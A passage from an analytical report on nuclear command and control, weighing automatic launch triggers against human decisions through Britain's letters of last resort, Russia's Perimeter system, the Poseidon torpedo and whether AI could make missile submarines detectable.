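| Letters of last resort (British, in use) | The prime minister chooses in advance, and the captain judges when the letter applies | Software would judge when the letter applies |

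An automatic relay is much less dangerous than an automatic trigger. The relay passes on an order that a person has given, so its worst failures are to lose a real message or to forward a forged one, and the submarine's crew would still check the codes. A trigger can create an order that nobody gave, and the crew's check would not catch it because the codes would be valid.

The airborne command post is the closest human-run equivalent to an automatic trigger. A general or admiral flies with a battle staff of about 20, and during much of the Cold War one of these aircraft was always in the air. Since 1998 the E-6B has combined the command post with the submarine relay, so one aircraft can carry both an officer who may give the order and the transmitter to send it. This fails if the aircraft is on the ground when the attack comes, or if the officer has no legal authority to act. More flying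 hours would address the first problem, and clearer delegation of authority would address the second.

The emergency communications rockets gave commanders another way to transmit orders. From 1967 to 1991 the US Air Force kept a small number of Minuteman missiles in Missouri with radio transmitters in place of warheads. A commander would have had a short order recorded on the transmitter, and the launch crew would have fired the missile, which would have broadcast the order to forces over a huge area for up to half an hour. The signal used ultra-high frequencies, which seawater blocks, so a submarine would have needed an antenna at the surface or an aircraft to repeat the message. The rockets could replace lost transmitters, but a leader still had to survive to give the order. The Soviet Union built rockets for the same purpose as part of Perimeter.

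Predelegation deals with the loss of leaders. Declassified records show that in the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no means to reach him. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of this arrangement. The main objection is that more people can then start a nuclear war, and one of them may misread a confused situation. Software that applied the same conditions would also depend on incomplete information and, unlike a commander, could not judge whether the conditions were badly written.

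Britain normally has one of its four missile submarines on patrol, and an attack on London could kill most of the government. Each new prime minister therefore writes a letter by hand to the captain of each submarine, who keeps it in a safe. The captain opens it only after concluding that the British state no longer exists. One reported test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. According to published accounts, the prime minister can tell the captain to retaliate, hold fire, use their own judgement or put the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

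A prime minister writes the letters months or years before an attack, without knowing who the attacker will be or what will be left to defend. A programmed response would have the same limitation. But the submarine is in no immediate danger, so the captain can listen for days before opening the letter and work out whether the government has been destroyed or the receiver has failed. Software could reach a conclusion sooner, but there would be no benefit. The letters also count against the idea that retaliation must be certain to deter, since an attacker cannot know what instructions they contain.

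Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry similar letters. Letters alone would not be enough for an American crew to launch, because the codes that unlock its weapons come in the launch message, while British crews reportedly need no code from shore. To copy the practice, the US Navy would also have to put the codes on board, which would make an unauthorised launch easier.

### Waiting, or deciding early and launching later

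Submarines are better suited to riding out an attack than any other part of the force. A president who waits learns whether the attack was real, who launched it, what it hit and which forces are left. If the alarm was false, the predicted time of impact will pass without an explosion.

The usual objection to waiting is that the United States would lose most of its silo missiles and any bombers still on the ground. That loss would matter to anyone who thinks those weapons are necessary for an adequate response, but the objection doesn't apply to submarines at sea. A stronger objection for submarines is that the president may die in the attack and the command system will work less well afterwards. The government could wait only as long as relay aircraft and their tankers could keep operating, but that would give it hours to act, compared with minutes for a launch under attack. Predelegation,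 more aircraft and mobile command posts would extend that period.

As a compromise, the president could decide during the attack but have the missiles launch later. Suppose a president chooses a response 15 minutes after the first warning, with impact expected at 30 minutes, and orders the submarines to fire two hours later. The order would stand even if the president were killed. The existing message format may be enough for this, since it already includes a time of launch, according to Knight-Boyle. If no warheads arrived, the president would cancel the order.

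The submarine's crew need a rule for what to do if they hear nothing more after the order. If the order stands unless it is cancelled, a lost cancellation turns a false alarm into a nuclear attack, and the president would not know whether the cancellation had got through. If the order needs a second message to confirm it, an enemy could stop the retaliation by destroying the transmitters before that message is sent. Requiring confirmation is safer, because a mistaken launch cannot be undone, while retaliation can still take place later if one transmitter survives.

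The president could also send the decision to the officer on the airborne command post, who would release it to the submarines only after nuclear explosions on American soil were confirmed. A person would still control the last step before the order went out, and would have better evidence than the president had. The detectors for such explosions are mainly on GPS satellites, and Hays warns that their modernisation has lagged. Better detectors would help here whether or not anyone built an automatic trigger.

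Under delayed launch, the president would still have only minutes to choose, without knowing the damage. But the order could later be cancelled, so an adviser who doubted the warning could argue for issuing it and waiting for the evidence. A president might also find it easier to approve a strike that seemed reversible, which would be dangerous if the cancellation then failed.

### Could AI make submarines findable?

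The case for waiting depends on the submarines staying hidden. Navies find submarines mainly by sound, either by listening for their noise (passive sonar) or by sending pulses and listening for echoes (active sonar). AI might combine data from thousands of sensors to pick up faint traces that human analysts would miss.

Governments are paying for such work. Britain is putting £90 million into autonomous underwater systems, sensors and AI to track Russian submarines, as Schuler (2026) reports in *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*. China has a programme called Transparent Oceans. In *Mike Horowitz Testimony*, Horowitz (2026) described it to a commission that advises the US Congress, and warned that public information was too limited for firm conclusions.

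DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) describes a submarine-detection system from a Chinese helicopter research institute that combines sonar readings with water temperature and salinity. It located the target in about 95 per cent of cases, but only in computer simulations. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, object that such a system would need several layers of linked sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on how each type of submarine sounds.

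Even a 95 per cent chance of finding each submarine would not make a disarming strike safe. If eight were on patrol and the chances were independent, the attacker would have a 66 per cent chance (0.95⁸) of finding them all, and would miss at least one about one time in three. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. One surviving submarine would probably be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

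False contacts are a further problem. Suppose a navy divides 40 million square kilometres of ocean into squares 10 km wide and uses software that wrongly flags one empty square in a thousand. Each search would produce about 400 false contacts along with the eight real submarines. A real contact also goes out of date quickly. A day after being detected, a submarine moving quietly at five knots could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, so the navy would have to follow it continuously.

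The defender can make all this harder with jammers, decoys and recordings of submarine noise. Stefanick adds that new sensors are easier to install and maintain near a country's own coast than across a distant ocean, which favours the defence of Russian and Chinese bastions. Modern submarines are already so quiet that crews sometimes fail to notice each other. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Warming seas may also be making submarines harder to detect, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that the range of acoustic detection shrinks as water warms in most of the areas it examines.

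Experts disagree about how long this advantage will last. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviews quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also finds the seas "far from transparent", though its finding covers only the present. David Stupples, cited in Asia Times, thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s.

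Two former American officials disagree in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* about how long submarines can stay hidden. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, thinks the United States cannot count on hiding such large submarines even for the next five to ten years, though he would still build the next class. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, does not think the oceans will become transparent soon, but he says even a 10 per cent increase in risk might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

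Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes the most detailed case for danger, arguing that AI could make military research and production so cheap that the United States or China could attempt a disarming strike in the 2030s. The attacker would strike in peacetime, when only a few submarines are at sea. Besides finding the submarines, it would need a vast missile defence to stop any missiles that survived. This defence might need about 100,000 interceptors in space, whereas the United States has 44 on the ground.

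They disagree partly because Sanchez and Stefanick reason from known sensors and the physics of the sea, while McGuire and Pimpale reason from the speed of AI progress. That progress has already been faster than Pimpale assumed when he expected AI to complete multi-day tasks by the early 2030s. By late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts several decades ahead. But faster research would not by itself get sensors installed across an ocean, and a government would have years to notice the installation. Winter-Levy points out that better analysis of data a navy already collects would be much harder to notice, so a country might not know that its submarines had become easier to find.

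If submarines could be found, leaders might feel pressure to use them before losing them, but an automatic trigger would be a poor solution. An enemy submarine following close behind could sink its target with a torpedo, which missile-warning satellites would not detect. In a long conventional war, a country might lose its submarines one at a time over days or weeks, so saving a few minutes in ordering a launch would not matter. Shanahan warns that automated launch would also make AI tracking of submarines especially destabilising, because each side would have more reason to attack early in a crisis.

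## Perimeter: how Russia's system for retaliation after decapitation works

Perimeter is the best-documented dead hand system ever deployed. Soviet engineers designed it to get a launch order to the surviving missiles after an American attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Its core is a set of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. Nobody seriously doubts that the Soviet Union built these rockets, but there is dispute over whether a person or a machine would decide to launch them.

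### Why the Soviet Union built it

According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a government commission in the late 1960s recommended that the Soviet Union ride out an American attack and then retaliate. Planners considered launch on warning but rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars, all on Soviet soil, would have detected an attack too late to allow a decision.

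A country can ride out an attack and then retaliate only if its orders still get through, and Soviet experts doubted that theirs would. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis by a former US Army officer, includes the recollections of A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester who advised the Soviet Defence Ministry. Kalashnikov compared the two countries' command systems for the General Staff. He counted eight fully protected command centres in the United States and none in the Soviet Union, where a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He estimated that only 2 per cent of the missiles in surviving silos would have launched after an all-out attack. Two research institutes put the share at 6 and 10 per cent.

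The Soviet government ordered work on Perimeter in 1974, as Topychkanov recounts in Boulanin's volume. Valery Yarynich, a colonel and communications specialist, was later given the job of making it work. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes the system he took over as troubled and "partially automatic". Perimeter was tested on 13 November 1984, when a rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test range in southern Russia and, about forty minutes later, an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites observed the launch, but it seemed unexceptional at the time, according to Smith (2009) in *The Dead Hand*. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

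Podvig reports that Soviet designers also wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

### The conditions for a launch

In peacetime, the Soviet launch equipment could not physically carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use their nuclear briefcases to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command.

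This command switched on the channels that carry launch orders without launching any missiles, so the leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence. They would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation. Even then they could hold back, for instance if only one warhead had exploded and it looked like an accident.

The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to act if the leaders died while they were waiting. In Podvig's account, supplemented by those that put a duty crew in the bunker, the post could order a launch only if all four of these conditions held:

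1. The leaders had already sent the preliminary command.
2. Sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions on the country's territory.
3. The post had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post.
4. The officers on duty decided to launch. (Some accounts leave this condition out.)

The command rockets would then take off from heavily protected silos and broadcast the order in flight to individual missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

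*Dead Hand System*, a page on the radio hobbyists' wiki HFUnderground, adds that the system shuts down if the line to the General Staff still works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, on the assumption that someone alive can give the order to retaliate. The wiki is a weak source, but its wording closely matches a passage that Boulanin's volume takes from a 2009 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson, so the detail probably comes from that article.

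In Topychkanov's account, the system has more checks but one less safeguard, because sensor data can put it on alert without any human action. It then requests a yes or no from the General Staff, then from the president's briefcase, then from any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and starts the retaliation only if nobody answers. Authorised commanders can see every change in its status and cancel it at any stage.

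This disagreement matters most for a surprise attack. If Podvig is right, the reserve post has no authority and the launch equipment stays switched off unless the leaders send the preliminary command before they die. A missile that reached Moscow within minutes, outside a crisis, could kill them before they sent it. Perimeter would then protect against decapitation only in a crisis that the leaders had already recognised.

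### Does a person take the last step?

Much of the testimony for a fully automatic Perimeter comes from interviews with retired Soviet officials that Hines printed in his thesis. His witnesses contradict one another, and their accounts differ from the one Thompson published.

| Witness | Position | Account of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | Sensors launch the command rockets, and nobody has to press a button |
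| Vitalii Kataev | Central Committee adviser on strategic arms | Leaders unblock the trigger in advance, and sensors then launch the rockets |
| Viktor Surikov | Missile engineer who said he helped design the trigger | The military leadership rejected the automatic trigger |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff strategist | The idea existed, but was too dangerous and went no further |
| Valery Yarynich (through Thompson) | Officer who worked on Perimeter | Launch authority passes to a duty crew in a bunker |

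Korobushin gave the most definite account. In December 1992 he told Hines that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would set off the command rockets. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger them by accident, he answered only that the system was off outside a crisis. But Surikov later said Korobushin was the adviser who had persuaded Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, to reject the automatic trigger. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had described a rejected design as real.

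Kataev's account supports Korobushin's, but the two are not independent, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. Kataev confirmed that the system was operating by the early 1980s, but Hines had asked him about the missiles, so his answer may not cover the sensor trigger. Danilevich first described a rocket that would launch after seismic evidence of a massive strike. Later in the same conversation, he said the General Staff had rejected automatic retaliation because it could start a war by accident.

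A document from the time is better evidence than these recollections. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and notified the enemy. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, made the document public and concluded that the Soviet Union never built such a system. Perimeter entered service in 1985, and Belyakov would have had little reason to complain if it already did what he wanted. Podvig's 2025 paper adds that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in this mode.

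Part of the dispute comes from the word "automatic". Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, introduced many Western readers to the system in a New York Times article in October 1993. He later wrote that radio posts near Moscow could launch the command rockets by remote control, which could then launch nearly the whole Russian missile force "without human intervention". In the comments under *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, Podvig replied that Blair had confused launching without the local crew with letting a machine decide to retaliate. A missile may be able to leave its silo without any action by the crew, but the silo is only carrying out an order received by radio.

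The two best-known popular accounts, Thompson's article and David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, appeared in 2009, and both say that officers staffed the bunker. Thompson drew on Yarynich, and Podvig cites Yarynich's 2003 book on nuclear command for the conditions that the reserve post had to check. Yarynich knew the system from the inside, but the accounts supporting a human decision also depend heavily on him.

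The evidence points to a semi-automatic system in which machines determined that the conditions were met and officers then launched the rockets. Podvig says no outsider knows how much freedom those officers had. If they were under orders to launch whenever the first three conditions were met, they would have had little to decide.

### Which forces receive the signal

All the accounts include silo-based missiles. Podvig mentions no others in connection with the command rockets, and Kataev told Hines that each rocket was linked to a particular group of land-based missiles. Thompson's account, as reported in Boulanin's volume, adds submarines and bombers. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel writing in the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, also included submarine missiles and described a system that made the decision by itself. The blog Russian Defense Policy summarizes his article in English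 on the same page as *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a translated 2018 Interfax news agency report.

The Interfax report suggests how both versions could be partly right. It describes Perimeter as one component of a larger Soviet command network called Link, which covered submarines but relied on aircraft to reach them. In a crisis, three Il-86 aircraft would have carried the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and each could trail an antenna 8 km long. Il-76 relay aircraft would have passed launch orders to distant regions, including submarines of the Northern and Pacific Fleets.

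This division of labour is likely because seawater limits a Soviet command rocket as much as its American counterpart. A rocket in flight cannot trail a very-low-frequency antenna, and at a higher frequency such as 30 megahertz, one metre of seawater would weaken its signal by a factor of about three billion. A submerged crew would need an antenna at the surface or a relay to receive the signal.

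A submarine in port could pick up the signal directly, and Surikov told Hines that submarines tied up at the pier might have taken part in a Soviet first strike. But Perimeter is for use after an enemy attack, which would probably have destroyed the ports.

The rockets' order may be able to launch silo missiles without a crew, but none of these accounts describes a way for the rockets to fire submarine missiles by themselves. For submarines, Perimeter is at most an emergency source of orders that the crew would still have to carry out, perhaps without knowing whether a person or a machine had issued them.

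### What is known of its present state

Topychkanov and Timoshenko both write that Russia took Perimeter off duty in 1995, and Timoshenko blames American pressure. But Yarynich said in 2009 that Perimeter was under continuous improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a long shutdown. The rest of the command system was also in trouble. *Strategic Command and Control*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a January 1997 letter in which Defence Minister Igor Rodionov warned President Yeltsin that nobody could guarantee the reliability of Russia's control systems.

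The clearest official confirmation came in December 2011, when Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter was on duty. He described it as a way to get the launch command to missiles that other signals could not reach. His description matches Podvig's account of a backup communications system, but it does not specify who would decide to use it.

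Viktor Yesin, who had been chief of staff of the same forces from 1994 to 1996, said in November 2018 that Perimeter was working and had even been improved. He had retired by then, so this was an informed opinion, not an official statement. The United States was preparing to leave the 1987 treaty that banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and it left in August 2019. Yesin feared that American missiles in Europe could destroy much of the Russian force in a first strike. He said Russia would have few missiles left to launch by the time Perimeter came into use.

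Yesin said that if the United States deployed new nuclear missiles in Europe, Russia would have to give up its doctrine of retaliation and plan to strike first. The Interfax report of his remarks gives no flight times, although such missiles would clearly reach Russia sooner than missiles from America. He did not ask for a faster trigger, and one like Perimeter would not have answered his objection, because Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. Viktor Murakhovskiy, a Russian military commentator, thought Yesin's proposal premature because Washington was still a long way from deploying the missiles.

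Topychkanov shares some of Yesin's doubts. He argues that too few Russian warheads would survive an American strike for mass retaliation. Russia had about 6,850 warheads in 2018, of which 1,420 were operationally deployed, compared with the Soviet Union's 39,000 or so when Perimeter entered service. But in one Soviet document that Podvig cites, planners assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Danilevich recalled that planners considered a tenth of the original arsenal enough to cause unacceptable damage. A tenth of Russia's deployed warheads in 2018 would be 142. Also, American missiles in Europe would mainly threaten bases and command posts on land, not submarines hidden at sea.

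Yesin did not say what the improvements were, and they may have been no more than replacements for old electronics. Timoshenko recounts that Kazbek, another part of the nuclear command system, reached the end of its service life in 1993, when most of the factories that made its microelectronics were now in foreign countries. Claims that Russia has added AI to Perimeter therefore need stronger evidence than reports of modernisation.

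### Russian views on AI and the launch decision

Russian specialists have written a good deal about AI in nuclear command. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), an annotated bibliography, divides them into two groups that seldom overlap. One group writes in military journals about early warning, command and the supporting work of running nuclear forces, while the other writes in international relations journals about stability and arms control. Some of these specialists fear that an enemy could use AI-enabled drones to attack Russian nuclear forces or command posts.

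The most direct Russian statement on launch authority quoted in Zatsepina's *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026) came in 2021 from experts at a Defence Ministry research centre. They recommended using AI to analyse the political and military situation when leaders consider using strategic nuclear forces, but leaving the final decision to "the relevant officials". Zatsepina finds that Russian military and political circles appear to agree that humans should keep full control, but still debate automating parts of early warning and command.

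President Putin called in 2022 for AI to be used at every level of military decision-making, and American researchers whom Zatsepina cites report Russian interest in AI for intelligence, command support and damage assessment. These are ambitions, and much of the work is secret. Zatsepina does not claim to know what AI Russia has installed in its nuclear forces.

Zatsepina's main argument is about how Russia understands deterrence. The Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back" than to frightening an enemy with the threat of punishment, and it includes active steps taken before an attack. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also calls for keeping an enemy uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. She warns that software built on one side's assumptions could misread the other side's signals and make a crisis worse.

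She does not test this conceptual argument on any working system, but it may help explain why Russia says so little about Perimeter. Belyakov's proposal depended on telling the enemy that automatic retaliation was switched on. A government that values ambiguity could gain more by confirming that Perimeter exists and leaving foreigners to guess how automatic it is.

### Does a dead hand calm a crisis?

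Some people who knew Perimeter say that it was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders themselves. *Perimeter, again*, a blog post that quotes Thompson's article, reports this view from two of Thompson's sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov. Zheleznyakov said the point was to "cool down all these hotheads". A leader who sees a doubtful warning and fears dying within minutes may want to launch at once. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can switch the system on and wait.

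A dead hand can give a leader reason to wait for stronger evidence of an attack before launching. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is real, and *d* the probability that waiting through a real attack would destroy the ability to retaliate. Let *V* be the value the leader puts on retaliating and *W* the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching at once looks better than waiting only if *p* × *d* × *V* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *dV*). If the leader gives *V* and *W* equal weight and waiting carries a 50 per cent risk of losing the ability to retaliate, the leader would launch when more than 67 per cent sure of the attack. If a dead hand cuts that risk to 5 per cent, the leader would have to be more than 95 per cent sure.

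This benefit does not require the enemy to know about the system. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which wasted most of its value as a threat, but the system could still have reassured Soviet leaders.

However, Perimeter reduces only one part of the risk in *d*, the loss of leaders and communications. It does not protect missiles in their silos from an enemy strike, which is why Yesin moved from praising the system to recommending a first strike. Submarines at sea avoid that loss of missiles with or without a system like Perimeter.

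The calming effect also does not depend on automation, because a reserve command post with a human crew would reassure the leaders just as well if they trusted the crew to act. Danilevich told Hines that the Soviet Union had turned to such a solution, with mobile and submarine missiles that would survive and several command centres that could each send the order. He also thought that faster equipment had weakened the case for an automatic system, because it left time to gather several decision-makers. According to Korobushin, radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, Moscow could get an order to every launch site in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready. That would leave more than 12 minutes for the decision. The estimate is optimistic for an attack by submarines close to the coast, but it shows how much time a government can save by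 automating the delivery of an order while leaving the decision to people.

There is little historical evidence that Perimeter made anyone more patient. Podvig's account suggests that even before Perimeter existed, the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions, so the system supported a cautious policy more than it created one. But Topychkanov writes that launch on warning was the main Soviet principle until the end of the Cold War, and Korobushin said that his forces had prepared to launch as soon as they detected an attack. If they are right, the Soviet Union kept its plans for a quick launch even after it had Perimeter.

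Russia's current doctrine raises the same doubt. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and he thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same. Still, Russia added the option when, according to Yesin, Perimeter was working, so having the system has not led the government to rule out launching before the first explosion.

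## Poseidon: an autonomous undersea weapon and the question of who launches it

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered torpedo, about as long as two city buses. After a submarine releases it, it steers itself to its target. Some analysts have suggested that Perimeter, Russia's "dead hand" system, could launch it. Nobody has published evidence that Russia has connected the two, and Poseidon is far too slow to help a government short of warning time.

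### Official figures and estimates

The project became public in November 2015, when Russian state television, filming a meeting over an officer's shoulder, showed a slide about a weapon called Status-6. Brookings' *Russia's perhaps not real super torpedo* repeats the BBC's translation of the slide, according to which the weapon was meant to destroy economic sites on an enemy's coast and create "wide areas of radioactive contamination". Press reports at the time, based on the slide, also gave a range of 10,000 km and a depth of 1,000 metres. President Putin officially announced the weapon in 2018. He said it could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and attack aircraft carrier groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure.

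Outsiders have estimated most of the rest. In *Poseidon*, a briefing for the Hertie School in Berlin, Lemmer (2022) collected the usual figures and marked several as only likely. In *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, Hruby (2019) worked from open sources and warned that Russian officials generally overstate what their new weapons can do and how soon they will be ready.

| Feature | Figure | Basis |
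|---|---|---|
| Length and diameter | 24 to 25 m, 1.5 to 2 m | Estimates |
| Speed | 110 to 130 km/h | Estimates |
| Range | 10,000 km | 2015 slide; Hruby gives 5,000 km or more, Lemmer "practically unlimited" |
| Depth | 1,000 m | 2015 slide, repeated by analysts |
| Warhead | Nuclear or conventional | Official |
| Explosive power | 2 megatons | Estimate |
| Planned number | 30, on four submarines | Russian media reports |

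The two speeds may come from confusing knots with miles per hour. Lemmer gives 70 knots, which is 130 km/h, but converts it to 110 km/h in one place. Hruby's 111 km/h is about 70 miles per hour.

### The submarines, the test and the reports of deployment

Poseidon is too big for an ordinary torpedo tube, so Russia needs special submarines to carry it. One of these, the Belgorod, is the longest submarine in the world at 184 metres. It began as an attack submarine in 1992, but the navy later had it rebuilt for special missions, and it joined the fleet in 2022. It can probably carry six Poseidons, and it also works as a spy ship and as the mother ship of a small deep-diving submarine.

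The Khabarovsk is the first submarine Russia has built from the start to carry Poseidon. It uses the hull of the Borei missile submarine without the missile section. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that work began in July 2014, that the shipyard launched the vessel on 1 November 2025 and that it first went to sea on 17 August 2026. The last date comes from Russian military blogs, since neither the shipyard nor state media had published anything about the voyage. A second submarine of the class is under construction, and Russia plans a third. Most sources expect each to carry six Poseidons, although Hruby reported eight. Eight on each of the three, plus six on the Belgorod, would total the 30 in the Russian media reports.

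In late October 2025 Putin announced a successful test of Poseidon. He said that a submarine had launched the weapon with a booster engine and that its reactor had then started and run "for a certain period of time", the first test to do both. The reactor has little shielding, so Naval News' *Russia's New 'Poseidon' Super-Weapon* infers that it would stay off while the weapon is aboard, or the crew would need more protection from radiation. If the reactor failed to start after release, the weapon would have only its booster. Putin gave no distance, speed or accuracy, so the announcement is evidence about Poseidon's propulsion but not about whether it can find a target an ocean away.

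Reports of Poseidon's deployment have been premature for years. In May 2022 the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific told Congress that the Belgorod would deploy with Poseidon that year, according to The Washington Times (2022). In January 2023 the Russian state agency TASS reported that the nuclear munitions were ready and would soon go to the submarine, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Round-up* (2023). *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs* (Aris, 2026), published in May 2026, announces deployment in its headline, but the evidence it gives is the launch of the Khabarovsk and the October test.

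Putin was more cautious. On 26 July 2026 he told sailors that Poseidon was in its final stages and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). The head of the navy said the same day that the fleet already had a submarine to carry it, according to RIA Novosti's *Носитель "Посейдона" уже есть в составе ВМФ, заявил главком* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the Belgorod is in service but the weapon is not. At the end of October the head of a civilian group that supports the navy said the Khabarovsk would join the fleet soon. Sputnik's report of that speech, *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026), still described combat duty for Poseidon as a goal.

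### Steering itself and deciding to attack

Articles about Poseidon often call it autonomous without explaining what it does on its own. Ballistic and cruise missiles have steered themselves to their targets for decades. Poseidon has to do so for days, under water that blocks satellite navigation signals. It could track its position by measuring its turns and changes of speed, and perhaps check the result against a map of the sea floor. The error grows with time, but a drift of 2 km a day would add up to at most 8 km over four days. That may be accurate enough for a very large warhead aimed at a coastal city, and navigating this way does not require machine learning.

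Ships are much harder targets because a carrier moving at 30 knots could be 5,000 km from its starting point after four days. Poseidon would need fresh information from Russian commanders or would have to find the ship by listening for it. Lemmer thinks either would be difficult to do without risking detection, and reports that some analysts doubt the anti-ship role for this reason.

Deciding to attack is a separate matter, and the machine's part in it depends on how Russia would use the weapon. If Poseidon travels straight to a preprogrammed city, the decision is complete when the submarine releases it. The crew would presumably check an order and carry it out, much as a missile submarine's crew does. Lemmer also raises the possibility of a vehicle that roams the oceans for months and attacks only when ordered. The order to attack would then come after release and go to a computer, with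 nobody on board to question it, notice that foreign radio stations were broadcasting normally, or refuse. Whether Poseidon can operate this way is unknown.

### Out of reach

Even the radio signals that penetrate seawater best cannot reach a weapon 1,000 metres down. Russia has a transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that works at 82 hertz, a frequency at which the signal weakens by a factor of about 2.7 every 28 metres. At 1,000 metres, the signal would be some 4,000 trillion times weaker than just below the surface. To receive an order, Poseidon would have to rise several hundred metres or send up an antenna, and probably slow down. Sound travels much farther than radio under water, but it would take almost two hours to cross 10,000 km, and an enemy could hear the signal, drown it out or try to imitate it. Poseidon's own noise at high speed might also mask the signal. Any reply from Poseidon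 would help an enemy find it.

It is therefore doubtful that anyone could recall a Poseidon after launch, and Lemmer lists this among the open questions. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but its flight lasts about 40 minutes at most. A Poseidon could travel for days, long enough for two governments to agree on a ceasefire or discover that the war had started with a false alarm. If no message could reach the weapon, it would still explode. Its designers could program it to come up at set times and check for a cancellation signal, but each stop would make it easier to find.

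Keeping a vehicle waiting at sea would be even riskier. As with a delayed launch from a submarine, somebody would have to decide in advance how it should respond if it stopped receiving messages. A vehicle programmed to attack in that case would be a dead hand that didn't need Perimeter, and a broken receiver could set it off.

Other countries would have trouble identifying a Poseidon by its sound. Lemmer asks whether Russia will build nuclear, conventional and unarmed versions, which a sonar operator might be unable to tell apart. Asia Times cites Maxim Starchak as saying that Russia has no obligation to notify the United States of Poseidon tests, so an American submarine that detected one heading west could mistake a test for an attack. If Russia used Poseidon against ships, the weapon's software could also select the wrong vessel, with nobody in contact to correct it.

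### Where the link to Perimeter comes from

The suggestion that Perimeter could control Poseidon comes from an article by Thomas Siu in the January 2022 issue of *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. According to Asia Times, Siu wrote that Poseidon can become a semi-autonomous second-strike weapon when Russia integrates it with Perimeter. After a nuclear attack on Russia, Perimeter could direct Poseidons already on patrol in the Atlantic and Pacific to attack American port cities.

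Siu's scenario depends largely on Poseidon entering service. Siu wrote before the Belgorod had joined the fleet, and more than four years later Putin still described the weapon as unfinished. No public Russian document, official statement or reported test connects Poseidon to Perimeter, so the link is an inference.

Aris repeated the idea in 2026 as something "some analysts believe". That adds little support, because his article probably draws on the same material as the one in Asia Times. The two share several other details, including the plan for 30 torpedoes and the history of two cancelled American anti-submarine missiles.

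The inference has weak points. It assumes that Perimeter can issue an order without a human decision, although the better evidence is that officers in a bunker would make that decision. It also assumes that Poseidons patrol by themselves and can receive the order. Perimeter's rockets broadcast to missile silos, and their signal would not reach a vehicle deep in the Atlantic.

A more modest and more plausible link would have the Belgorod receive an emergency order through a relay aircraft or an antenna at the surface, after which its crew would release the torpedoes. This would require no new technology, but Poseidon would then be another weapon under the existing chain of command, still launched by a crew.

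### Ninety-one hours

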